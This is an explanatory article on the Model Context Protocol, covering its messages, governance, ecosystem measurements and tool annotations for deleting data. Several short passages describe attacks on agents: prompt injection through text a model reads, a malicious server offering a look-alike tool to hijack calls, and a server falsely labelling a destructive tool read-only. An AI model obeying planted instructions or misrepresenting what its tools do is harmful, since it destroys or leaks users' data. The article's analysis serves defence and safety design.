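# The Model Context Protocol and the safety of tools that write and delete

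## What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on large language models to outside software and data. A language model only produces text. To look up an appointment, query a database or delete a file, it needs another program to perform the action and an agreed way to request it. MCP standardises the format of the request and the reply, so an application from one company can use a program from another without either company writing code for the other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the protocol in November 2024. Since December 2025, a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, has hosted it.

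Much of the traffic over MCP is harmless reading, but the same message format also carries requests to send mail, pay invoices, run code and erase records. The effects of a mistake in one of these requests persist after the conversation ends. The standard specifies the form of such requests precisely but says much less about when a program should carry them out.

### The M × N problem

MCP began when David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, became frustrated with copying code back and forth between his code editor and Claude Desktop, the company's chat application, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?*. In an interview for Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl C when you have MCP* (2026), he recalled discussing the problem with a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and recognising a familiar pattern. Each application, such as an editor or chat program, needed a separate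 connector for each source, such as the file system, web search or a database.

Suppose 5 applications each need to reach the same 40 services. Without a shared interface, developers write up to 5 × 40 = 200 connectors, each with its own conventions and bugs. If both sides agree on a single interface, each application and each service needs one adapter, for a total of 5 + 40 = 45. Adding a sixth application would then require one more adapter instead of 40 more connectors.

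In general the comparison is between M × N and M + N, and the saving is

MN − (M + N) = (M − 1)(N − 1) − 1.

With M = 5 and N = 40, the saving is 4 × 39 − 1 = 155. With one application and 40 services it is −1, because a company would write 41 adapters instead of 40 connectors. With two applications and two services, both approaches need four. A shared interface therefore saves work only when several applications want the same services, which gives its inventor a good reason to give it away. M × N is also an upper bound, since few applications want every service. Adapters also differ a good deal in the work they take.

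MCP was modelled on the Language Server Protocol, a standard for code editors. Osmani explains in *LSP for AI* that before this standard, every editor had to build its own support for every programming language; afterwards, a language server written once worked in any editor that supported the protocol. MCP similarly reduces the number of adapters people write, but the comparison is less helpful about risk. A language server mostly gives a programmer information about code, whereas an MCP server may empty a mailbox. A common interface also doesn't reduce the number of possible pairings. The 5 applications and 40 services can still be combined in 200 ways, and a user may well be the first person to try a given combination.

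### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol's architecture page divides the work among three roles. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or code editor. It runs the model or calls one over the network, and it keeps the conversation history. The client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server over MCP. The server is a program that offers tools and data, either as a process on the user's machine or as a remote service. A user who connects an editor to a code repository and a notes collection has one host, two clients and two servers, and neither server has access to the other.

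The language model is not on this list because it never sends or receives MCP messages. The host describes the available tools to the model in whatever format that model requires, reads the model's choice, and has the client send the corresponding message. The host's code therefore always runs between a model's decision and a server's action, and any check on the decision can go there. The architecture page accordingly makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements, while servers are supposed to be "extremely easy to build".

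The host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context that server needs. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that a server receiving a request to delete a note cannot determine from the request whether the user asked for the deletion or the model misunderstood something.

Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that the model can call. Resources are data that a host can add to the model's context, such as the contents of a file. Prompts are reusable templates for an interaction, such as a standard request for a code review. The risk of unwanted changes comes mainly from tools, because they are used to act on the world.

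### One exchange, message by message

A small server for personal notes might have two tools. `list_notes` returns the identifier and title of every note, and `delete_note` removes the note with a given identifier. A user has connected a chat application to this server and asks the application to delete the shopping list from March.

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention in which one program sends the name of a method, some parameters and an identifying number, and the other program answers under the same number. The client begins by asking which tools exist. Under the revision of the specification dated 2026-07-28, the request looks like this:

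```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list",
  "params": { "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
      { "name": "example-chat", "version": "1.0" },
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {} } } }
```

The `_meta` block gives the protocol version, the name of the client software and the optional features that the client supports (here none). Every request must repeat the version and the features because this revision removed sessions. Nobody verifies the client's name, and the Model Context Protocol's schema reference advises servers not to rely on it for security decisions.

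The server replies with its tools:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      { "name": "list_notes",
        "description": "List all notes with identifier and title",
        "inputSchema":
          { "type": "object", "additionalProperties": false } },
      { "name": "delete_note",
        "description": "Delete the note with this identifier",
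        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "note_id": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["note_id"] } } ],
    "ttlMs": 300000, "cacheScope": "public" } }
```

Each `inputSchema` describes the arguments a tool accepts in machine-readable form. `list_notes` takes none, and `delete_note` requires one string. The `ttlMs` value lets the client reuse the list of tools for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, before requesting it again. A program can check a call against these schemas, but they don't indicate that `delete_note` is destructive. Only the tool's name and English description do, unless the server's author has also filled in the optional annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour.

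The host now places the names, descriptions and schemas in the model's input next to the user's request. Tools in MCP are "model-controlled", in the phrase of the Model Context Protocol's page on tools: the model may pick one on the strength of its own reading of the context and the user's prompt. In this case it first picks `list_notes`. The client sends the call, and the reply includes a note `n17` with the title "Shopping, March" and a note `n18` with the title "Shopping, April". The model then picks `delete_note` with the argument `n17`, and the host forwards that choice:

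```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "delete_note",
              "arguments": { "note_id": "n17" },
              "_meta": { … } } }
```

If the server is remote, the client also copies the method and the tool's name into two HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. The headers were added so that a gateway at the edge of a company's network can route or authorise a call without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An administrator could block `delete_note` for everybody at the gateway. The headers do not show which note a call concerns, so a rule for particular notes would need the message body or another header that the server's author has chosen to define.

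The server deletes the note and answers:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Deleted note n17." } ],
    "isError": false } }
```

The host passes the text to the model, which tells the user that the March list is gone. A server may also return the same information in `structuredContent`, a field for structured data that other programs can process more easily. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, having two fields has confused both server and client developers, and the maintainers plan to redesign this part of the interface.

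A server marks a reply `complete` when it is final, and `input_required` when it needs something further, such as an answer from the user, before it goes on. `complete` does not mean that the operation succeeded, because a failed deletion can also return it.

MCP has two ways of reporting failure. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, such as `remove_note`, the server returns a protocol error with the code −32602 and a message that the tool is unknown. If the model calls the right tool with an identifier that does not exist, such as `n71`, the server returns an ordinary result in which `isError` is true and the text explains the problem. The two are separate because a model can often repair the second kind of mistake. Clients should therefore pass these execution errors to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and try again, while passing on protocol errors is optional. Retrying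 is useful when a date is in the wrong format, but it is riskier with `delete_note`, because a model that learns there is no `n71` may try another identifier, and that call may well delete a real note.

All of these replies are the server's report of what happened. The client cannot confirm from this exchange that note `n17` was deleted, or that no other note was. The host could call `list_notes` again, but that reply would come from the same server.

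### Reading, writing and destroying

The messages do not show that `list_notes` is a read operation and `delete_note` is a write operation. A read operation changes nothing outside the conversation, while a write operation does. A destructive operation is a write that deletes, overwrites, sends, pays or executes in a way that is hard or impossible to reverse. `delete_note` is always a write, but whether it is destructive depends on the server. It is destructive if the server erases the text permanently, but hardly so if the server moves the note to a bin from which the user can later restore it. The request and the reply can be identical in both cases.

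A further property concerns repetition. An operation is idempotent if it has the same effect on the world whether a program calls it once or several times with the same arguments. Write *S* for the set of stored notes and *D* for the operation of deleting note *n*. Then

*D*(*S*) = *S* \ {*n*}, and *D*(*D*(*S*)) = (*S* \ {*n*}) \ {*n*} = *S* \ {*n*} = *D*(*S*).

The second deletion finds nothing to remove, so `delete_note` is idempotent. It is still destructive, because nobody can recover the text of *n* from a set that no longer contains it. Idempotence makes it safe to repeat a correct call, but it doesn't protect against the model choosing the wrong note, because the first call already deletes it.

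The definition is about the notes and not about the replies. A server may well answer the first call with "Deleted" and the second with an error, and the operation is still idempotent. The little proof also assumes that *n* always means the same note. If the server gives the identifier `n17` to a new note after deleting the old one, a repeated call removes the new note too. Some further tools that the same server might offer show how the properties combine:

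| Tool | What a call does | Destructive? | Idempotent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | returns identifiers and titles | no | yes |
| `create_note` | stores a new note under a new identifier | no | no: two calls leave two notes |
| `replace_note` | overwrites the text of one note | yes, if the server keeps no old versions | yes |
| `delete_note` | erases one note by its identifier | yes | yes |
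| `delete_oldest_note` | erases whichever note is oldest | yes | no: each call takes another note |

The last tool is the most dangerous of these for a program that repeats its calls. Like `list_notes`, it takes no arguments, so its schema is just as simple.

### What the protocol leaves open

Like most internet standards, the MCP specification capitalises the key words in its rules. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks strong advice that a developer may depart from for a good reason. The safety of a deletion depends largely on which word the relevant rule uses, or whether there is a rule at all.

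MCP has no rule about whether an action is wise. A `tools/call` request includes a tool's name and its arguments, but has no standard field for the user's own words or the reason for the call. A request to delete the April list is therefore valid even if the March list was meant. MCP also has no general method for undoing a call, so each server's developer decides whether to provide a bin, a backup or neither.

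According to the tools page of the Model Context Protocol, "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and clients should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user the arguments. The same page states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", a sentence that dates from the first revision, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024). A host that deletes notes without asking anyone ignores the advice but still conforms to the standard.

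The written rules for servers are stricter. Servers MUST validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. But a client cannot tell from the messages whether a server does these things. A tool named `delete_note` could erase one note, hide it, or erase the notebook that contains it, and return the same success message each time.

There is a reasonable case for leaving so much out of the protocol, because the host can account for things that a protocol cannot, such as whether a person is present. A job that tidies files overnight runs when nobody is there to approve its actions, and a confirmation that suits a code editor would frustrate users of a voice assistant. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) makes a related argument about logging and other functions that the maintainers are retiring from the protocol. It argues that MCP is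 strongest when it defines the contract between client and server and leaves neighbouring concerns to systems that already handle them.

The argument works well for logging, where mature alternatives exist. For approval, it shows that a standard should not prescribe a dialogue box, but not that a server should have to work without knowing whether anyone could refuse the call. The notes server's developer may have assumed that every host asks before deleting, and has no influence over which hosts connect. A field in which the host declared whether a person is present would solve part of this problem without dictating any design, though the server would have to trust the host unless the declaration came with some proof. The 2026-07-28 revision has no such field. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 2026 lists "human-presence attestation", a way of telling interactive clients from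 unattended agents, among topics still under discussion.

### Revisions and governance

Anthropic released the specification along with software libraries for developers, support for local servers in Claude Desktop, and ready-made servers for products including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, according to its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The specification has changed a good deal since. Under the protocol's versioning rules, each version is identified by the date of the last change that broke compatibility with earlier software. The first version is dated 2024-11-05.

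Early revisions came quickly and sometimes reversed one another. In March 2025 the maintainers added batching, which let a program send several requests in one message, and in June they removed it without a notice period. Model Context Protocol's *Spec feature lifecycle and deprecation* cites this episode as a reason for a formal policy. According to Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025), the June revision also added structured tool results, authorisation based on the web standard OAuth, and elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question. The November 2025 revision added experimental support for long-running work.

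On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Under the terms in Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction.

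Those maintainers published the current revision on 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate calls it the largest since launch, and it broke compatibility with existing software in several places. To make such breaks rarer, the maintainers now normally wait at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it. Software for older revisions remains in use in the meantime. A client and a server can each support several versions, and a server rejects a request in a version it does not support and lists the ones it does. A host may therefore use servers built for different revisions in a single conversation.

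A small group of people controls the text of the Model Context Protocol. Its governance page lists two Lead Maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who can veto any decision, and six other Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Membership belongs to individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules. Those changes need the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the consent of the Linux Foundation's project company. The move to a foundation changed who owns the protocol but had much less effect on who decides what goes into it.

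Anyone who wanted to turn the advice about human approval into a requirement would have to submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal to this group and supply a test. Since the 2026 revision, such a proposal cannot become final until the project's conformance suite, a set of automated checks on MCP software, contains a matching scenario. That condition is easier to meet for rules about the form of messages, which a program can check, than for rules about whether a person had a real chance to say no.

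*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026), published in November 2026, announced two releases of the protocol a year, in March and September. The next is due on 30 March 2027, instead of the earlier target of December 2026. New features must be final two and a half months before a release, so a new rule on approval that is not ready by mid-January 2027 will have to wait at least until the release of 28 September.

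## How the protocol's growth changes the way agents are deployed

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions towards a goal. Before MCP, the company that built an agent usually also wrote its tools. A shop's refund agent might have had five tools, for looking up an order, checking the return rules, issuing a refund, sending an email and passing a case to a person. The developers could test all five together before launch and give each one only the access it needed.

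MCP lets users add tools to an application after its developers have finished it. A user might connect a chat application to a mail server by one author and a payments server by another, a combination that quite possibly nobody has run before. *Everything Wrong with MCP*, an early critique by a developer who uses the protocol every day, describes this as letting users bring their own tools.

### Joining servers that nobody tested together

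Most hosts are now open-ended in this way. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, used a language model to classify 1,723 host applications from GitHub and checked its answers against hand-labelled samples. They found that 59.5% were general-purpose, typically chatbots that users adapt by connecting servers of their choice. The developers of such a host cannot test it with its tools because they don't know what the tools will be.

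Server developers have the same problem in reverse. The analytics company PostHog publishes figures on the software that calls its server. In one week in autumn 2026, its *MCP leaderboard* listed 15 models and 15 kinds of host. The largest host, Claude Code, had only a 32% share, and another 3.5% came from custom code that PostHog's developers have presumably never seen.

Permissions combine in ways you can't see from any one server's settings. An agent with *r* tools that read private information and *s* tools that send information to somebody else has *r* × *s* routes from a private source to an outside recipient. If the agent has four sending tools and its user connects a file server with three reading tools, it gains 4 × 3 = 12 routes. A web search counts as sending, since the query goes to another company. *Everything Wrong with MCP* describes a user who connects Google Drive and the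 publishing service Substack, then asks for a draft post about a recent medical experience. The model reads the user's lab reports and puts private details in the draft. Both servers work correctly and the user approved both connections, but nobody approved putting lab results in a blog post.

Testing each server separately would not catch this. A company that has approved 100 servers has in effect allowed 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 sets of three. Most of these sets will never occur, but servers can interfere with each other even in a small set. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, found 18 tools from different servers that all send email through Gmail, with names such as `gmail_send` and `send_gmail_message`. If a user connects two of them, the model's choice depends on descriptions that their developers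 wrote independently. A malicious developer can exploit this by offering a tool called `write_secure_file` to a host that already has `write_file`.

When something goes wrong, it is also harder to say who should have prevented it. The server's developer receives the request without the conversation that led to it, and the host's developer, who has the conversation, often lacks the server's code. Majeed and colleagues compare MCP servers with ordinary software libraries. A programmer writes each call to a library into the code, so a reviewer can find every place where the program deletes a file. With an MCP server, the model decides during the conversation which tool to call. Libraries also have package managers, which record a program's dependencies in a file with a standard name. MCP hosts have no standard name for the file that lists their servers. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appears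 in only 30.7% of the hosts that use such a file, so a security team cannot easily search for the servers its colleagues have connected.

### What the growth figures count

The usual measure of MCP's growth is the official MCP Registry, a public catalogue in which anyone can publish a server under a name. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reconstructs the registry's recent history from stored copies. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) uses two downloads of the complete catalogue, and *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy taken in October. Later counts come from an adoption tracker in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which its publisher updates monthly, and from AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*.

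| Date in 2026 | Servers in the official registry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 3,510 | Bharti |
| 14 July | 16,548 | Afsar |
| 28 July | 18,966 | Bharti |
| 22 August | 24,135 | Afsar |
| 24 October | 49,562 | Wang and colleagues |
| 15 November | 64,935 | *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* |
| 5 December | 78,140 | AgentMarketIndex |

Bharti counts only active servers, and AgentMarketIndex includes a handful of entries from another catalogue, but such differences in definition are small next to the growth. The registry gained about 195 servers a day between Afsar's two sweeps and about 400 a day over the following two months.

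The mix of servers is also shifting toward remote services. Between the two sweeps, the share of servers available only as remote services rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, while the share available only as packages to install locally fell from 50.4% to 43.6%. Afsar rightly says that two snapshots do not make a trend, but the October copy shows the same shift. In August, 54.8% of servers offered a remote address, either alone or alongside a package. In October at least 63% did, even though Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition. The shift matters for safety because the operator of a remote service can change its code at any time without the user installing anything.

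Other figures measure different things. Tang and colleagues collected 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces, but these came from only 124,267 separate code projects, or about three listings per project. They extracted 1.33 million tools from those projects. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) counted 78,302 candidate server projects in June, and it is a coincidence that this almost exactly matches the registry's size in December. It also found 16,165 projects that appeared to use MCP servers, and 9,200 entries in those projects' settings that named a particular server. Such an entry shows that somebody configured a connection, but the connection may never have been used.

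*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) examined 33,319 GitHub repositories that engage with MCP and found that their growth peaked in March 2026. The registry grew fastest after that date, so some of its growth may come from developers registering existing servers or from companies whose code is not public.

Download counts are larger still and harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software libraries by July. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) gives the company's November figure as over 700 million, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier. Automated build systems often download the same library again on every run, so 700 million downloads could come from far fewer developers.

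Use is also very uneven. AgentMarketIndex could measure installs for 24,806 of the 78,140 listed servers, and ten of those servers accounted for about 65% of the measured installs. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP calls as in January. It gives no starting number, so the ratio shows rapid growth but not the number of calls.

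A year earlier the ecosystem was much smaller. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gathered 17,630 entries from six marketplaces over 14 days. About half were placeholders, abandoned projects or otherwise invalid, which left 8,060 servers and 341 clients. Of those clients, 80.9% could connect to only one server at a time, so they rarely faced the problem of untested combinations.

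### How many published servers start

To find out how many listed servers work, Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active servers that run on the user's machine and come from npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. A test program launched each server and attempted a handshake, the opening exchange in which a client and server agree on a protocol version. If the handshake succeeded, the program requested the server's list of tools. Afsar supplied no passwords or keys, repaired nothing and did not retry.

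Of the 400 servers, 195 (48.8%) completed the handshake, 150 (37.5%) failed to start, 53 (13.3%) needed credentials, and two had packages that were no longer available. According to Afsar, missing credentials are the standard explanation for why researchers cannot test a public server, but nearly three times as many servers failed to start.

The same program had previously tested a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, of which 16 (66.7%) completed the handshake. Afsar treats the gap of 17.9 percentage points as the size of the error that hand-picking introduces, but 24 servers are too few for that precision. If four more had failed, the rate would have been 50%, almost the same as in the random draw. It is easier to defend the claim that hand-picking raises the rate, because people recommend servers that worked for them and researchers keep the ones they can get running. Afsar's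 other example is MCPZoo, a research collection whose builders used AI agents to repair servers and got 37,288 of 64,611 to run well enough for analysis. A repaired collection cannot show how many servers were broken when users found them. The hand-picked set also looked better on the optional tool annotations.

Popularity is also a poor guide to security. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 registry servers for common weaknesses. The median server had one star (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), and star counts had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses (0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1). Only the most popular tenth of servers did noticeably better, with serious findings in 7.5% of them, compared with 11.1% overall.

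A few packages account for most installs, so a study of popular servers may describe a typical user's experience quite well. A random sample of servers is more relevant to someone who searches the catalogue for a server that can do an unusual job, and to an agent that searches it on its own.

A single attempt without credentials can fail even if the server works. The cause may be a temporary network fault or a database missing from the test machine, and a server that exits because it finds no access key can look much like a broken one. Afsar therefore treats 48.8% as a lower bound on the share of servers that could ever start. The July revision of MCP also abolished the handshake, so a server that supported only the new version would have failed the test, though such servers were probably rare. A successful handshake shows only that the server is running, not that `delete_note` deletes the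 right note.

The sample of local servers came from a single package catalogue, which made up about 31% of the registry. For remote servers, Wang and colleagues contacted 1,000 randomly chosen addresses on 24 October and again on 24 November, also without credentials. In October, 292 required a login and 40 were unreachable. In November, 119 were unreachable, and 47 of those failures involved one hosting address, so a fault at one host can remove tools from many agents at once.

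### What companies report

Companies can avoid part of this uncertainty by choosing servers centrally. *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 practitioners at eight companies. Nine of the practitioners worked in financial technology and 11 in internet businesses. Each online interview lasted 90 to 120 minutes and followed the same 31 core questions. Ten participants later clarified their answers in a second, shorter interview.

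The financial firms connected models to internal systems, such as the task tracker Jira, and avoided outside interfaces. Although MCP is an open protocol, they used it with a closed set of tools. The internet companies used MCP for programming, extracting data from documents and moving information between systems, including external ones. They worried more than the financial firms about attacks, particularly prompt injection, in which someone makes a model act against the user's wishes by planting text in material it reads.

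All 20 participants said the hardest part of fixing a fault was finding where it occurred. One developer described a sequence of ten tasks that paused at the fifth to consult the model and might then start again from the first. If it did, and one of the first four tasks was a payment, the company would pay twice. Many participants also complained that MCP selects tools by matching keywords. The protocol contains no such rule, so the fault probably lay in the hosts or frameworks around it. Ordinary users would probably find it even harder than these specialists to tell the layers apart.

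Only about 30% of teams could control access to individual operations, and most of the others distinguished just between administrators and regular users. An agent working for an administrator could then do almost anything the administrator could. Only 20% of participants reported active defences, such as software that looks for prompt injection.

Participants still preferred MCP to its main alternative, function calling, in which a developer describes the tools directly to one company's model and writes the code that runs them. Around 80% said MCP was more complex to set up, but 90% thought it made their systems easier to expand. All participants said function calling required new work for each model platform.

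These are the opinions of people who had already adopted the protocol. The researchers chose participants for their expertise, so the sample leaves out companies that tried MCP and gave up. The percentages are also only approximate, since the paper attributes one concern to 80% of the 11 internet practitioners, which would be 8.8 people.

### Whether a shared layer makes agents safer

Because a shared protocol gives every tool call the same format, a company can write one program to log calls and one set of rules to block them, instead of adding both to each connector. Majeed and colleagues found that 90.8% of hosts already log at least some MCP activity, and 77.2% let users switch particular servers or tools on and off.

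The common format also makes formatting mistakes easy to catch. Afsar checked the 2,766 tools offered by the servers that started and found no fatal error in any tool's input schema. Outsiders can also study the servers more easily. Kraishan and Bharti could examine thousands because developers had published them in one catalogue, whereas nobody can survey the private connectors that companies wrote before the protocol.

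But logging records a deletion without preventing it, and somebody still has to decide which tools to switch on. MCP lets people connect new tools much faster than anyone can review them. In early autumn, the registry was gaining 400 servers a day. At one hour per server, reviewing them would have taken 50 people working eight-hour days, and the registry has grown faster since then.

Servers also change after a review. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 370 cases, a server kept its name while its address moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a user's software receives no notice and cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

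The 51.1% figure covers only servers with more than one version, and it falls to about 21% when measured against the whole registry. Similarly, Bharti found that about a quarter of servers changed their entries over 89 days. Keeping up with these changes looks feasible, even if each description is rechecked as soon as its text changes, as Bharti recommends, because only about 39 descriptions changed each day in the month to 28 July. New servers arrived about five times as fast that summer, so most of the work is examining them for the first time.

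Neither study could observe the most important changes, those to what a tool does, because the registry does not store tool definitions. An author can alter what `delete_note` does while the registry entry stays the same. A company could instead inspect the tools on a running server, but this is often difficult when the server is remote. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, examined 179 remote addresses and found that most servers require a login, which also keeps out automated scanners. The operator of a company's gateway must therefore obtain credentials for such a server before checking whether it is safe to use.

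Despite weak checking in the registry, Kraishan's scan found no overtly malicious instructions in any server's tool descriptions, although a pattern-based scanner would miss disguised ones. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a serious weakness, most often because they accept network connections without a login. Better defaults in the software that developers use to build servers would remove many of these weaknesses without anyone reviewing the servers individually.

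Some developers object that MCP's extra layer is often unnecessary. Guo and colleagues quote a Reddit user who thought that most MCP servers "don't really need to be MCP". A practitioner in the study by Chen and colleagues said that each additional service is another thing that can fail. For an agent with five stable tools and one model, function calling is probably simpler and easier to test, and the developer knows in advance everything the agent can do. The case for MCP is stronger when several applications need the same tools.

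Models can also make more mistakes when they have many tools. *Everything Wrong with MCP* argued that assistants become less reliable and more expensive as users connect more servers, because descriptions and results fill up the model's input. Models have improved greatly since then, but the problem remains. In October 2026 Tang and colleagues reported that four models completed more tasks when the available tools were grouped by function instead of given in one long list, with a gain of up to 12 percentage points when there were many tools.

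Another alternative is the command line, the text interface programmers already use to run software. An agent that can type commands can run the programs already on the machine without an MCP server or a list of tools. MCP use is still growing quickly at one company, however. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports figures from Andre Landgraf of the database company Neon, whose MCP server had received about 14% more tool calls each week since August, a rate that doubles traffic roughly every five weeks. Neon has an MCP server to promote, and its figures measure use rather than safety.

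The command line has a clear safety disadvantage. Unless somebody restricts it, an agent with a command line can do whatever the user's account can do, including deleting every file the user owns. An MCP server can offer `delete_note` and nothing else, so an administrator can allow or block that one operation. This control works only if the tool does what its name and description suggest.

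## How a tool declares that it writes or deletes

A tool's name often doesn't show what the tool does. `delete_note` is clear, but `sync_notes` might only copy notes from a phone, or it might also erase every note that the phone no longer holds. The maintainers of MCP therefore added tool annotations in the March 2025 revision. These optional fields in a tool's definition let a server's author state whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether a program can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. A host could then run a read-only tool immediately but ask the user before running one that deletes.

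### The four fields

Each field is either true or false, and the Model Context Protocol schema gives a default for any field that the author omits:

| Field | Meaning if true | Meaning if false | Default | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | the tool may modify it | false | all tools |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive updates | the tool only adds things | true | tools that write |
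| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | repeating it may have a further effect | false | tools that write |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | the tool works in a closed domain, as a memory tool does | true | all tools |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have no meaning when `readOnlyHint` is true, because a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything and can be repeated without harm. The toolkit documentation for Nuxt, a framework for building websites, describes read-only tools as safe to retry. Four true-or-false fields allow 16 combinations, but these have only ten distinct meanings, two for tools that only read and eight for tools that write.

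The schema contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, and no field records whether the user can undo a call. A tool's author could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false for sending an email or making a payment, because the first adds a message to an inbox and the second adds a transaction to a ledger, although neither is easy to take back. To catch such calls, a host would have to ask the user about every tool that both writes and reaches outside systems, whatever its `destructiveHint`. A deletion that moves a note to a bin is easy to reverse, but it isn't an addition, so setting the hint to false would be inaccurate.

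The boundary of the "open world" is also vague. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a Model Context Protocol blog post from March 2026, notes that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's machine, depending on where the server runs. The field also matters after a call, because text the tool brings in from outside may carry a prompt injection.

### Annotating the notes server

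The notes server described earlier offers `list_notes` and `delete_note`. Suppose its author also offers `add_note`, which stores a new note under a new identifier each time. With the descriptions and input schemas left out, suitable annotations would be:

```json
[
  { "name": "list_notes",
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true,
                     "openWorldHint": false } },

  { "name": "add_note",
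    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false,
                     "destructiveHint": false,
                     "idempotentHint": false,
                     "openWorldHint": false } },

  { "name": "delete_note",
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false,
                     "destructiveHint": true,
                     "idempotentHint": true,
                     "openWorldHint": false } }
]
```

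Adding a note is not idempotent, while deleting one by its identifier is. All three tools work on one private store, so the author sets `openWorldHint` to false. That value describes what the tools can reach, not whether the text they return is safe. If the user pasted a web page into a note, `list_notes` or a tool that reads the note can still pass text written by a stranger to the model.

Neither tool in the exchange shown earlier had annotations, so a host should apply all four defaults to each tool and assume that it may modify things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and may reach outside systems. These assumptions suit `delete_note` fairly well but are wrong for `list_notes`, and the host cannot use the annotations to distinguish the two.

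The defaults are also easy to lose in code. In the Model Context Protocol library for the programming language Python, an omitted field has the value `None`, and the true default appears only in the documentation. Python treats `None` as false in a condition, so the obvious check misses tools whose authors left the field out:

```python
# Wrong: never asks if destructiveHint is missing
if hints.destructive_hint:
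    ask_user()

# Right: asks unless the author has ruled out destruction
if hints.read_only_hint is not True and hints.destructive_hint is not False:
    ask_user()
```

According to the maintainers' March post, clients vary in how strictly they honour these cautious defaults.

### Why the fields are only hints

A server's author writes the annotations for its tools, and the server sends them with the list of tools. No third party checks them against the code. The Model Context Protocol tools page therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The schema adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server.

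MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers raised this problem during the original review, before the fields became part of the standard. He asked what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The maintainers compromised by calling all the fields hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. According to the March post, most clients assume that a user who installs a server trusts it.

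Suppose a server labels `list_notes` as read-only, but its code also erases every note more than a year old. The user asks what is on the shopping list, and the model picks `list_notes`. The host sees the read-only label and sends the call without asking the user to confirm. The server erases 40 old notes and returns the titles of the rest, with `isError` set to false. All of these messages are valid. If the host calls `list_notes` again to check, it receives the same shortened list.

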